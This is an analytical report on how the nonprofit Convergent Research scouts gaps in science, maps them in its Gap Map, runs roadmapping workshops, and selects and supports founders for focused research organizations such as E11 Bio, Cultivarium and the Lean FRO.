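# How Convergent Research Finds and Prepares Leaders for Focused Research Organizations

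## What Convergent Research does and why its projects need founders

Convergent Research is an American nonprofit that looks for tools and datasets whose absence holds back a whole scientific field, and helps set up temporary organisations to build them, which it calls focused research organizations (FROs). Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent in 2021. Its staff survey fields, find people willing to lead a team, help them plan the work and introduce them to donors, but leave building the tools to the teams. Once an FRO exists, Convergent's staff sit on its board and take on part of its administration. Nearly all published accounts of this process come from Convergent or its partners, and there are few outside checks.

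E11 Bio, one of the FROs, is developing an imaging system to make mapping a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025). The system would let other people investigate questions they cannot afford to study now, though it would not settle any question in neuroscience by itself. Marblestone and Gamick's precedent is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of sequencing a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and researchers then used sequencing for many things its developers had not foreseen.

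### What counts as an FRO

For their first projects, Marblestone and Gamick looked for work that a team of 10 to 30 full-time employees could do in three to seven years with $20 million to $50 million. At the middle of each range (20 people, five years, $35 million), that comes to about $350,000 per employee per year, enough to pay engineers industry wages and buy a good deal of equipment.

Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* defines an FRO by more than its size. A full-time founding team must lead it, and it must pursue a goal fixed in advance, with measurable technical milestones. Its output is a public good, meaning here something that others can use freely or cheaply and that would not earn any single company enough profit to justify building it. As the project nears its end, the team has to get that output into use, for instance by releasing the data, licensing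 the technology, spinning out a company or nonprofit, or joining a larger programme.

This definition has loosened with experience. Convergent lets an FRO change its strategy but not its goals. Marblestone and Gamick report that they at first copied the specific, quantitative milestones of the US military research agency DARPA, but found that nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. They now advise a fixed overall aim with near-term goals that the team redraws several times a year. Sam Rodriques, who devised the FRO with Marblestone, goes further in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with both men from late 2025. He treats the usual five years as a guideline for funders and does not object to three separate projects where the mission needs them. So "prespecified" is best read as describing what the team will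 have built by the end, much more than how it will get there.

Convergent also describes several kinds of proposal that people mistake for FROs:

- A professor wants to do what the lab already does, with more money. That work should stay in the lab.
- Someone wants to put 20 excellent researchers in one building and let each follow a separate project. This makes no use of the team.
- A founder wants charitable money for what could be a startup. It should be a startup, because there is far more venture capital in the world than philanthropic money for science.
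- A scientist wants to attack the most famous problem in the field directly. Often an unglamorous instrument that many groups need would do more for progress.

### Why existing institutions leave such work undone

The case for FROs is that academic incentives discourage some kinds of research, such as work on little-studied organisms. In *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, an article about Convergent's launch, Marblestone explained that a biologist who chooses such an organism waits a long time for the first good paper, and so for the next grant. It is therefore sensible for a university lab to choose an organism that everybody already knows how to handle. One of Convergent's FROs now makes tools for studying the neglected ones. University labs also find it hard to hire many engineers at industry wages, or to spend years on work that yields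 no publications.

A company that needs a product within a few years will pick the familiar organism too, and if a startup does build a shared tool, the value tends to go to other people. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, is an example. Convergent has an FRO for mathematical software, and Marblestone says that companies worth over a billion dollars are now emerging in AI for mathematics, partly because of such tools. A startup that charged mathematicians to use Lean might have kept more of that money, but fewer mathematicians would probably have used it.

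National laboratories build expensive shared equipment, but Convergent complains that they can be slow to take up a new opportunity and that anyone with an idea must first win over a large bureaucracy. The FRO idea grew out of talks among researchers who were mostly working on brain mapping in one MIT laboratory. Such researchers may see exactly what their field lacks, but they have no authority to direct a government laboratory to build it.

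An ARPA-style programme, named after DARPA and its sister agencies, avoids some of this by giving one manager a budget to coordinate teams in existing institutions, each working on its own part. Forest Neurotech, for example, is an FRO developing a minimally invasive brain-computer interface based on ultrasound. For the same task, an ARPA-style manager might contract a company for the device, a university group for the software and a hospital for the human studies, and the three teams would still answer to their own employers. In an FRO, they have the same employer and work on the same system every day. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, a proposal for new federal grants, similarly criticises existing research centres, including the US Department of Energy's Energy Innovation Hubs, as mostly loose collaborations.

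Convergent's own favourite examples support its argument less well than the ones above. It points out that no university astronomy lab could have launched the Hubble Space Telescope and that no startup would have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Both statements are true, and they show that labs and startups have limits. But governments paid billions for these machines, so the examples don't show that projects a hundred times smaller go unbuilt. The evidence for that has to come from cases like the neglected organisms.

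Marblestone and Gamick also concede that government-funded and endowed research centres have produced many crucial tools. They claim only that such centres are poorly placed to assemble a mixed team of scientists and engineers quickly when somebody notices a new gap. That seems plausible, though they run the alternative to these centres. Convergent does say that an existing institution should do a project if it can do so without badly distorting its mission.

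### From a policy paper to a parent organisation

In September 2020, before the idea had an organisation behind it, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) urged the next US administration to create FROs. Each would be independent of existing universities and laboratories, work on a single problem, and be structured like a startup. Rodriques and Marblestone were fellows of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that published the paper through its Day One Project.

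Convergent's first backing came from philanthropy. Marblestone held a fellowship at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Futures launched Convergent as the first initiative of a new network for supporting exceptional people, and its funding helped establish Convergent and several early FROs. The first FROs were mostly in biology, which Convergent attributes to the expertise its staff happened to have. Proposals soon came from other fields. In MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, Marblestone said the group had been pleasantly surprised by the range of fields with suitable problems, including climate, materials science and chemistry.

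Government money on the scale the 2020 paper envisaged has come only recently. The US National Science Foundation now has a programme called X-Labs, worth up to 1.5 billion dollars, for independent research organisations. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in July 2026, the federation's head, Daniel Correa, presents X-Labs as building on FROs. He also acknowledges critics, including the MIT economist Pierre Azoulay, who doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. Correa is not a neutral judge of the results, because his organisation published the original proposal.

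Convergent has grown quickly for a nonprofit of its age. It reports in *About us* that it has secured almost 400 million dollars from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021. Spread over ten or eleven FROs, that would be 36 to 40 million dollars each, which fits the published range, although some of the money presumably pays for Convergent's own work.

The exact number of FROs is unclear. Marblestone and Gamick wrote of "almost a dozen launches" in autumn 2025, and Convergent describes itself as having almost a dozen "subsidiary" FROs. In a late 2025 interview, Marblestone put the number at "10 FROs and counting", with one or two more likely to follow in the UK in 2026.

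Rounding and timing explain most of the spread. The rest probably comes from what each author counts, since Convergent has also helped others establish similar projects, a few FROs have already turned into new nonprofits, and some, such as Bind Research in the UK, arose outside Convergent. The most useful count for studying how Convergent produces leaders is the number of FROs it launched itself, which Marblestone put at ten in late 2025.

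On 2 November 2026 Convergent Research announced that Marblestone would step down as chief executive and become a strategic adviser on 1 December. The notice on its home page does not name a successor. The profile *Anastasia Gamick* lists her as Convergent's co-founder and president and as a board member of at least six organisations, including Forest Neurotech. Everything Convergent has published about its methods so far dates from Marblestone's tenure, and the next chief executive may well run things differently.

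### Why nothing starts without a leader

Most research projects begin inside an existing organization. A university lab has a professor on salary before the grant arrives, a national laboratory has staff and buildings, and an ARPA manager hires teams that already exist. An FRO has no such host. Convergent can act as its parent and supply some administration, but until a founding team leaves or turns down other jobs to commit to the project, there is nobody to recruit the engineers, choose between technical routes or answer to the donors.

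Marblestone and Gamick recall an early worry that good scientists would not give up academic freedom, decades of job security or valuable company shares to join an untested kind of organisation with an end date. They say the worry proved unfounded. Their recruits have included heads of academic departments and people who had run large projects elsewhere, and the only real difficulty has been competing with big technology companies for some very highly paid positions. This is encouraging, but it covers only the people who accepted, and Convergent has published no figures on how many people it approached but failed to recruit.

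Marblestone and Gamick's early surveys suggest that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities would suit an FRO. They say this is many more than Convergent can support, and they are looking for new funding mechanisms and partners, including government agencies. They do not describe leaders as the scarcest resource, and a project needs funding as well as a leader to launch.

Convergent says that it does not fund FROs directly and instead tries to match each founding team with a donor. Hindustan Times' *America's new era of private science*, however, says that Convergent gives FROs their 20 to 50 million dollars. Both descriptions may be partly right, since donors can give through Convergent, but a candidate who impresses Convergent's staff still has no budget until a donor agrees to fund the project.

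The leader also matters well before launch, because the founding team writes the full proposal and defends it to reviewers. In the 2025 interview, Marblestone advised would-be founders to combine scientific, technological and management skills, to leave the exact division of roles open at first, and to make sure every member is "all in" on the same aim. Sometimes such a team arrives with its own idea. In other cases, Convergent has to find a team. Its job advertisement *Field Strategist* describes a role that involves scoping possible projects in a field and then working with recruiters to pitch them to potential founders.

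By Convergent's account, the path from a gap to a working organisation runs roughly as follows:

1. Convergent surveys a field for missing capabilities, through interviews, workshops and commissioned papers, and records many of them in a public database, the Gap Map.
2. A candidate leader submits a proposal of a few pages, or Convergent recruits someone for a project that it has already identified.
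3. Staff and outside experts judge whether the project needs an FRO at all.
4. Convergent looks for a donor with a serious interest in it.
5. With a potential donor in view, the founding team writes a long technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for getting the output used, and experts review it.
6. Donors commit the money, and the founding team starts work full time and hires.
7. Convergent supports the leader through board seats, shared services and advice until the FRO hands over what it has built.

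## Mapping gaps and meeting the people who see them

Scientists usually have little reason to write down what their field lacks. Grants pay for the next experiments and journals publish finished results, so a plan for a tool that would take 20 engineers to build has no obvious reader. Marblestone and Gamick found that it often makes no sense for researchers to sketch such a plan unless someone credible asks for it and can offer a tangible opportunity. Convergent's staff therefore ask researchers for these plans, and talk to funders at the same time.

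### Asking what a field lacks

Two of the questions appear on Convergent's home page, *A mission control for frontier technology*. What tool would unblock your entire field? What open dataset would transform it? Convergent Research lists several more that it considers central to surveying any field:

- Which technologies could open up progress in several domains?
- What constraints set the limits of what is possible today?
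- Could someone bypass those constraints altogether?
- What should people attempt if money and coordination were no obstacle?

The last question matters because researchers learn to think of projects that fit the grants they can win. In *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, Marblestone (2025) argues that science suffers when people plan only projects the size of the most common grants, such as the R01 awards of the US National Institutes of Health. For example, neuroscientists might wonder why nobody can yet map every connection in a mouse's brain, but they have no occasion to work out the answer during a normal grant cycle.

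Convergent explores these questions by convening workshops, commissioning technical papers, reviewing the literature and running competitions. It has also hired fellows to track what particular fields are missing, and supported white papers on how an FRO or another kind of organisation could fill those gaps. An open call it ran with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) drew nearly 100 applications. Marblestone expects AI tools to keep making published work easier to survey, but he still values candid conversation with the people who did the work above anything else. That seems right, since failed approaches and abandoned plans for tools rarely appear in journals.

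The talks with funders give scientists a reason to take the questions seriously. They may also bias the search, because staff who know what donors want this year could easily judge an answer more promising when it matches what those donors want. Marblestone and Gamick do not discuss this risk.

### Choosing among the answers

To decide which gaps matter most, Convergent borrows the "tech tree" from strategy games, in which players must acquire simple technologies before the complex ones that build on them. Finished products sit at the tips of the branches, while a few capabilities near the trunk support many branches. Convergent prefers gaps nearer the trunk. Its database includes the idea of a platform for adapting new species of microbe to laboratory work, which would be fairly near the trunk because many kinds of biologists could use it. It also includes the idea of a daily nasal spray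 against respiratory infections, which would be at a tip even if it helped many people.

Marblestone also describes the test in terms of dominoes. He would ask how many fall after the first one, and focus less on how novel or interesting the first one is.

Nobody has drawn the tree for science in advance, though, the way designers do for a game. Even the developers of DNA sequencing didn't foresee many of its later uses. In practice, applying the test means guessing how many people would use a tool, which probably favours tools whose uses are already easy to imagine.

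For the search as a whole, Convergent adapts a model from *A Vision of Metascience*, a 2022 essay by Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu on improving scientific institutions. Nielsen and Qiu describe a funder as a detector and a predictor. As a detector, it looks for "intellectual dark matter", their term for important ideas that scientists have but existing funders never see. If a funder offered hundred-year grants, for instance, it might learn of valuable projects that nobody proposes today because no grant lasts that long. As a predictor, the funder has to decide which ideas will matter. It could change this process too, for example by backing the proposals that reviewers disagree about most instead of those with the highest average score.

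A funder can therefore miss a good project by never hearing of the idea or by misjudging it. Nielsen and Qiu present FROs mainly as a way to fix the first problem. They admit that nobody can know beforehand how many hidden ideas exist, but think that past successes such as the Human Genome Project make it worth looking. They offer the model as an aid to inventing new funding schemes and do not claim that it describes real funders accurately. The first FROs predate the essay, so Convergent probably saw it as a good description of what it was already doing.

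Convergent's staff look for bottlenecks and for projects that might remove them, consider how the resulting technology would reach its users, and rule out projects that existing institutions could do. Their search for gaps has left a public record of questions, workshop reports and a database. Their predictions are much harder to inspect, because Convergent publishes no ranking of gaps and no forecasts that anyone could later compare with results. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, a reply to Nielsen and Qiu, argues that the main obstacle to improving scientific institutions is the difficulty of running experiments and comparing alternatives. Convergent faces this difficulty too, because it has launched about ten FROs in very different fields and there is no matched set of rejected gaps to compare them with.

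### The Gap Map

Convergent released the first version of its database, the Gap Map, on 15 April 2025. It covers what Convergent calls fundamental development, meaning work that fits neither the "research" nor the "development" in R&D but that whole fields need. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* links three kinds of record:

- An **R&D gap** is a problem that may need a coordinated programme to build some mid-sized piece of infrastructure.
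- A **foundational capability** is a tool, technology or dataset that could help close the gap.
- A **resource** is anything that bears on building the capability, such as an organisation already working on it, a funding programme, a scientific paper, a roadmap, a proposal, a patent or a person.

According to Convergent Research, the map spans 20 scientific fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build organisations. Anyone can suggest an addition through an online form.

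The entry *Limited Understanding of the Chemical Reaction Space* shows how the records fit together. The gap is that chemists have only a rudimentary knowledge of possible reactions and the catalysts that drive them, and lack the large datasets on making and processing materials that good predictive models need. Convergent links three capabilities to this gap, including a more comprehensive map of reactions and catalysts and an open dataset combining existing databases, which are now separate or behind paywalls. The dataset would include each compound's structure, how chemists made it, its spectra (roughly, its fingerprints under infrared light and in a magnetic field) and its biological activity. An AI model trained on this data might predict from a compound's structure alone how to make it and what its spectra would look like.

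This could plausibly be an FRO because the output is a single dataset that many laboratories would use, and a company that assembled it would have good reason to keep it private. But Convergent's short description leaves a founding team to work out how many compounds the dataset should cover, what it would cost and whether the owners of the paywalled data would cooperate.

Some entries are more precise. For home diagnostics, Convergent quotes a strict definition of success from an essay by Jacob Trefethen. The test must cover at least three pathogens and be available over the counter, and a combined test for flu and COVID does not count. Other entries are much looser. One of the two capabilities under *Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure* is a "Civilization Reboot Toolkit" for restoring essential services after a widespread failure, described in one sentence.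 The map also includes interstellar probes, new grant programmes and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. It is clearly wider than a list of possible FROs, since a tax is not a project that 20 engineers could complete in five years.

Convergent says the map is neither comprehensive nor ranked by priority, and hopes to add information on urgency and likely impact later. Marblestone and Gamick call the search for gaps systematic, as does Schmidt Futures' *Creating Platforms for Scale*. The questioning may be systematic, but Convergent has so far published only a sample of the gaps.

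The estimate that 100 to 200 missing capabilities would suit an FRO needs similar caution. Marblestone and Gamick attribute it to their early roadmapping work and do not explain how they counted. The number must depend partly on how one divides the work into projects, since mapping the brain could be one project or five. It would also change if universities learned to do some of this work, or if better software made some of it cheap enough for an ordinary laboratory.

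At Convergent's usual budgets, the full set would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion. Even the low figure exceeds the X-Labs programme's ceiling. Convergent could not fill all of these gaps alone, even if there were really only 50.

### Turning a gap into a roadmap

An entry in the Gap Map describes a missing capability in a sentence or two. Somebody still has to find out whether the capability is possible and how to achieve it, and Marblestone's guide explains how to get a group of researchers to do this.

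He suggests looking for a topic where people broadly agree that reaching the goal would be transformative but disagree about whether it is feasible soon. The goal also has to be precise. "Alzheimer's" is too vague, because a group that met to discuss it would end up talking about too many different things. Mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain for a large but reasonable sum is specific enough that people can use numbers to argue about it.

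For the workshop, Marblestone would invite people who know their field deeply and are frustrated by its barriers, and balance them with newcomers. The group needs to question assumptions while keeping real physical limits in mind. Because the participants often come from different disciplines, they first have to teach one another the basic concepts and the state of the art. He recommends asking a few of them to open with risky, speculative talks so the others feel free to speculate too.

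One person who can work across the disciplines then leads the writing. This person breaks the problem into parts, helps each participant contribute to the parts they know best, and combines the results, questioning assumptions throughout. Convergent has published a report from one of its own workshops of this kind, on solid-state sources of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

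Marblestone describes six kinds of document that this work can produce. He does not regard the list as final, and a single roadmap can combine several types.

| Type | Purpose | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape analysis | List who is working in an area and on what | Does it include work from non-obvious sources, and does it sort the approaches in a way that exposes gaps? |
| Technical roadmap | State a technical goal and all the possible ways to reach it | Can one measure success? Do the routes cover every option without overlapping? Does it find the real limits on each route? |
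| Pipeline analysis | Get more output from a process such as drug development | Does it divide the process into clean steps, account for cost and yield at each, and estimate convincingly what a change would achieve? |
| Opportunity analysis | Estimate the value of funding something | Are the numbers convincing, and do they allow for failure and for what would happen without the funding? |
| Agenda-setting manifesto | Propose a new capability and a programme to build it | Does it give concrete criteria for success and identify the limiting factors? |
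| Vision paper | Introduce new concepts for a largely uncharted field | Marblestone gives no separate test and warns that such papers may inspire more than they direct |

The technical roadmap is the most useful of these for planning an FRO. Marblestone especially likes roadmaps that show that something seemingly impossible is only very hard, in a finite number of specific ways. More than a decade ago, he worked on one about recording the activity of a whole mouse brain. Such a roadmap might begin with the limits that physics places on each method and then address whether each limit is fundamental or can be worked around.

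Roadmapping only works where somebody understands the constraints. Marblestone says a roadmap to human-level play at the board game Go would have been hard to write in advance, because nobody knew what qualities a solution needed. *Roadmapping research*, an Effective Thesis guide with a very similar checklist, recommends settling early on whether you understand the system well enough to draw firm conclusions by reasoning backwards from the goal.

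As evidence that roadmapping matters, Marblestone traces the Human Genome Project to meetings at Cold Spring Harbor in the 1980s, and the US government's BRAIN Initiative to a gathering of scientists in 2011. These cases show that a large project can grow out of a planning exercise, but they include only exercises that worked. A 2007 nanotechnology roadmap on his own reading list has not led to a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

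### The risk of repeating a field's fashions

Experts tend to share their field's assumptions, and when asked what the field needs, they may name whatever their colleagues are excited about. Marblestone partly accepts this objection. He says that even scientists well practiced in reasoning from first principles stay within their field's assumptions unless someone gives them a setting in which to challenge those assumptions.

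This is the reason for including newcomers and opening with speculative talks. He also tells organisers not to aim for consensus. The finished roadmap should combine several perspectives, and may contain routes that no single participant could fully describe or even believes in. Technical roadmaps have a further check, because a method's physical limits do not depend on its popularity. This seems to me the most reliable safeguard, though it only helps determine what is feasible, not which goals deserve the effort.

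*Roadmapping as process* warns that the consensus these exercises build carries risks. It reports that when Motorola introduced its technology roadmaps in 1987, it required a minority report alongside each one. Marblestone's guide has no such requirement, so how much dissent the synthesis includes depends a good deal on who writes it.

The Gap Map gives mixed evidence. Convergent says it built the map with the help of researchers "in our ecosystem", and it thanks 38 people by name for feedback and ideas, including Nielsen, whose model it uses. Several of the capabilities concern the danger that AI will gradually displace human influence over economies and governments, which AI safety researchers were discussing a great deal when the map came out. But the map also includes routine monitoring of lead in children's blood, ways to detect and neutralise mould toxins in food, and more study of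 pregnancy and menopause. These subjects are not glamorous, and a survey that recorded only current enthusiasms would probably have missed some of them.

### How mapping brings in possible leaders

Asking people what their field lacks is also a way to meet those who might do something about it. Marblestone pictures his ideal workshop participants as bursting out of lab coats that have become too tight. People that frustrated may be more willing than most to leave a secure post. Whoever leads the writing of a roadmap has also shown that they can divide a technical problem among specialists and combine their work, which is a large part of running an FRO.

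Convergent invites such people directly in some of its materials. The Gap Map's resources include individuals trying to launch or promote projects of this size. Convergent Research's *Launching Convergent’s Substack* (2025), which announced a newsletter about missing technologies, asked readers whether they were scientists who wanted to lead or join a different type of team. It also claimed that science is short of essential technologies, not talent. If that is true, there should be plenty of capable people to meet.

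It is much less clear how many founders Convergent has found this way. The closest documented case is the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that develops methods for analysing proteins. In 2018, Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov published a paper on how to measure proteins in single cells with far greater sensitivity and throughput. Marblestone treats the paper as a technical roadmap and says it led to the institute's founding. Slavov is also among those thanked in the Gap Map.

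But the paper appeared three years before Convergent existed. Specht and Slavov had identified the bottleneck and worked out possible solutions by themselves, and Marblestone does not say how Convergent came to work with them. Neither his guide nor his article with Gamick describes anyone who attended a Convergent workshop or answered its questions and then founded an FRO, though this may well have happened. The case does support a simpler way of scouting, which is to read researchers' published roadmaps and approach the people who wrote them.

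### Lean, from hunch to organisation

Marblestone and Gamick had a hunch that better tools for mathematics would have wide effects, because so much other science depends on it. The field seems an unlikely place to find missing infrastructure, since much of the work needs only pen and paper. The hunch may have come partly from Marblestone's own background, as well as from any survey. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* mentions formal mathematics among the many things he had worked on.

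Early in its roadmapping, Convergent Research picked out Lean, the proof-checking language. Lean lets mathematicians build on long proofs by people they have never met, without having to check the proofs themselves or trust someone else who did.

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and in 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO to develop it further. As Lean's creator, de Moura was the obvious candidate for founder, so Convergent did not have to discover an unknown one. The harder task was presumably to persuade him that an FRO was the right home for Lean, but Marblestone and Gamick do not describe that conversation.

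Lean has since also become important for AI. A language model can produce a convincing but incorrect proof, but Lean will reject it, so developers can let a model make many attempts and keep only those that pass. Marblestone and Gamick also hope that AI will help people prove theorems about software, which could make it more secure. They cite Lean's adoption by many mathematicians as an example of an open-source tool spreading without a sales effort.

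This is fairly good evidence that mathematics was a sound choice of field. It is weaker evidence for what the FRO added, since Lean already had users before 2023 and Marblestone and Gamick give no figures for its adoption before and after. They also chose to describe a hunch that succeeded, and do not say which other fields they had hunches about or how many of those hunches failed.

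## Who is chosen to lead

Convergent published its clearest description of a good leader in early 2025, when it advertised for founders in the UK. It wanted ideas for FROs that fitted ARIA's priorities, and it offered the best teams a six-month programme, the founder residency, in which to develop them. According to Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*, the ideal founder:

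- has identified a bottleneck in science or technology whose removal would allow transformative progress
- has a plan, at least in outline, for a coordinated system that would remove it
- wants to build and lead an organisation devoted to that task
- brings unusual expertise, creativity and drive, even without formal experience as an entrepreneur

Reviewers can judge the bottleneck and the plan from a written proposal more easily than they can judge whether an applicant wants to lead an organisation and has the drive to do it. Convergent also interviewed applicants and held a finalist day.

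The list does not include a doctorate, a publication record or any particular seniority. The strictest condition was that, if ARIA funded the project, the founding team had to run it full time and launch it in the UK in the second quarter of 2026. Applicants could keep their jobs during the residency, but the full-time requirement ruled out a professor who hoped to lead an FRO while running a laboratory.

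Convergent accepted individual founders but strongly encouraged them to find a partner with complementary abilities, and it set up an online platform where applicants could look for one. It expected everyone on a team to be equally committed. It said teams with both technical and operational expertise had been the most successful, which is plausible because the people running an FRO have to choose between scientific approaches and also hire, budget and manage. But Convergent had launched only eight public FROs by then, and it did not define success. The first wave of FROs was only beginning to hand over its work that autumn, so Convergent probably meant that such teams were making better progress or had found it easier to get started.

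This call has produced only two FROs so far, and Convergent chose most of its American leaders before it published these criteria. Comparing those leaders with the criteria can show whether they resemble the people Convergent now asks for, but it can't show how well the criteria work.

### The founding leaders

Convergent Research's *Ecosystem* lists ten American FROs. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) introduces Convergent's first two British ones, Meridial and Echo Labs, which launched in April 2026. The table below covers all 12. Most details come from short profiles that the organisations publish about their own people, and the career stages are rough judgements based on those profiles. A blank cell means missing information, not a lack of experience.

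| FRO | Founding leader | Previous post | Career stage | Earlier management experience | Has the leader changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio (brain mapping) | Andrew Payne | Graduate student, MIT | Early | | No, as of August 2026 |
| Cultivarium (neglected microbes) | Henry Lee | Director of genomics, Pandemic Response Lab | Middle | Directed genomics at a large COVID-19 laboratory; co-founded or advised startups | No |
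| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (protein analysis) | | | | | |
| EvE Bio (how drugs interact with their targets) | William Busa | Independent consultant to biotechnology companies | Late | Founding chief scientific officer of a company; led a product development organisation | Yes, in November 2025 |
| Lean FRO (mathematical software) | Leonardo de Moura, with Sebastian Ullrich | | | | |
| Forest Neurotech (ultrasound brain interfaces) | Sumner Norman | Researcher, Caltech | | | No, as of May 2026 |
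| [C]Worthy (ocean carbon removal) | | | | | |
| Dragonfly (astronomy) | | | | | |
| CHI-FRO (models of the human mind) | | | | | |
| Imprint (immune memory) | | | | | |
| Meridial (imaging living brains) | Mehmet Fisek | | | | Launched April 2026 |
| Echo Labs (ecosystem forecasting) | Kaja Wasik | | | | Launched April 2026 |

The four leaders whose previous post is known were at very different stages of their careers. Payne was a graduate student immediately before he ran E11 Bio, according to The Org's *Andrew Payne*, an entry in an online staff directory. Busa had already had several careers, according to Convergent Research's *William Busa*. He started in academia at Johns Hopkins University, then had a founding role at Cellomics, which made tools for drug discovery, then took a management job at the medical technology company Becton Dickinson, and finally worked in consulting.

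Lee and Norman fall in between. According to Convergent Research's *Henry Lee*, Lee was at a testing and genome surveillance laboratory set up for New York City during the pandemic. Convergent Research's *Sumner Norman* traces Norman's FRO to his research at Caltech but does not give his rank there.

The four leaders whose previous posts are listed were a graduate student, a university researcher, a laboratory director and a consultant. None is described as a professor at the time. Two had experience with startups, although Lee's profile doesn't make clear which companies he founded and which he only advised. Marblestone and Gamick mention department chairs, but they are describing founders, leaders and technical staff together. The professors may be in the blank rows, or they may have joined an FRO that someone else was leading.

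Nearly all the leaders have a doctorate, although the British call did not require one. The exception is Elaine Houskeeper, EvE Bio's current chief executive, whose highest listed degree is a master's in statistics. Convergent Research's *Elaine McVey Houskeeper* says she built and led data science teams at several startups and helped them grow until their investors could sell.

### Founders who brought the idea

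The leaders fit Convergent's first criterion best, because several had run into the bottleneck in their own work. Lee is the clearest case. Asimov Press' *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* traces Cultivarium to his postdoctoral research at Harvard about a decade ago, when he was studying *Vibrio natriegens*. This microbe divides in less than ten minutes, twice as fast as *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, so it could speed up many experiments. But Lee needed five years to publish the first molecular tools for growing and engineering it. Cultivarium now tries to make this kind of work much faster for other microbes.

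Norman likewise brought his own line of research to Forest Neurotech, and de Moura had created Lean long before it had an FRO. The link between Payne's earlier work and his FRO is slightly less direct. Convergent Research's *Andrew Payne* credits him with methods at MIT that combined DNA sequencing with microscopy, including a way to read a genome inside an intact cell. E11 Bio labels neurons with molecular codes and reads them under a microscope, which seems a natural continuation of that work, though other people in the same circle were also thinking about brain mapping.

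The founders of Meridial and Echo Labs answered a call for proposals, so they presumably arrived with ideas too, though Convergent listed areas it found promising in the call and encouraged people who had already thought about one of them to apply. It is unclear who first had the idea for EvE Bio.

At least three leaders clearly or probably brought the idea, and de Moura brought the software itself. No profile describes a leader whom Convergent recruited to a project someone else had thought of. But Convergent does advertise for staff to do this kind of recruiting, so it may well have happened at one of the other FROs. Founders' profiles are also unlikely to mention that the idea came from someone else.

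The first two leaders came from circles that Marblestone knew well. He did his doctorate with the Harvard geneticist George Church, according to his biography in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023), and Lee was later a research fellow with Church. Payne was a visiting student in the MIT brain-mapping group where the FRO idea emerged. Convergent therefore probably knew much more about both men than it could have learned from an application form. Choosing people from familiar circles is a sensible way to pick the first leaders of an untested kind of organisation, but it cannot find people outside those circles. The open call in Britain was a way to reach them, and written criteria matter more when the applicants are strangers.

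The table can't be used to determine which traits make an FRO succeed, because Convergent has not published the backgrounds of the people it turned down and most of the projects are still running. Payne, who has no management experience listed, still leads E11 Bio, while Busa, who had decades of it, has handed over the chief executive job. Two cases are too few to count as evidence against management experience, and a change of chief executive is not a failure.

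### Co-founders and their roles

In the 2023 interview, Marblestone said that each FRO had one person in a role like a chief executive's, who reported to the funders and was ultimately responsible for the results. Some were mainly scientists, some had a more operational background, and some had a mix of the two. Where a scientist leads, a chief operating officer can help carry out the plan, and Convergent coaches the scientist in management. Marblestone said that not every FRO has to be run by someone like Elon Musk, and the aim is to let an entrepreneurial scientist do the job.

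E11 Bio follows this pattern. Payne is the inventor, while Jun Axup Penman runs day-to-day operations. She was previously a partner at IndieBio, a programme that invests in young life science companies. According to E11 Bio's *Jun Axup Penman*, she funded and advised more than 160 companies there and has also been a founder of two companies herself, one in biotechnology and one that made science toys.

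The other teams combine skills differently:

- **Cultivarium.** Lee's co-founder, Nili Ostrov, is the chief scientific officer. ATCC's *Nili Ostrov, PhD*, a speaker's biography, says she led large-scale COVID-19 testing at the Pandemic Response Lab, where Lee ran genomics. Both therefore had scientific training and experience of running a large operation.
- **EvE Bio.** Busa knew cell biology and the business of selling laboratory tools, and Houskeeper knew statistics and software teams. This suits a project whose output is a large dataset.
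- **Forest Neurotech.** Norman had two co-founders. Tyson Aflalo had been executive director of a brain-machine interface centre at Caltech and had led clinical studies with paralysed people, according to The Org's *Tyson Aflalo*. Will Biederman is an electrical engineer who had worked on health sensors, and The Org's *William Biederman* lists Google and its sister company Verily among his employers.

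Counting these co-founders, five of the eight founders whose backgrounds are known had already run a department, a research centre or a team in a company. Each of the four organisations has had at least one such person near the top, if E11 Bio's Penman is included. This fits Convergent's stated preference for teams with both technical and operational skill. It might also reflect what donors were willing to fund, since a donor asked for tens of millions of dollars will probably want someone who has managed people before.

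Shared history is as common among the founders as complementary skill. In three of the four organisations, two founders had worked for the same institution: Lee and Ostrov at the Pandemic Response Lab, Busa and Houskeeper at Becton Dickinson, and Norman and Aflalo at Caltech. Lee and Ostrov are also a couple, who met during his work on *Vibrio natriegens*. Former colleagues know a good deal about how each other behaves under pressure, which strangers matched through a platform have to find out later. The number of British applicants who found a partner through the platform is not public.

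Convergent says that individuals may apply, and it has meant it. Echo Labs has three founders (Wasik, Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank), but ARIA names only Fisek as the founder of Meridial, which received the larger of the two awards. The size of the award probably has more to do with the cost of building microscopes than with the founders, but having one named founder did not stop Meridial from winning it.

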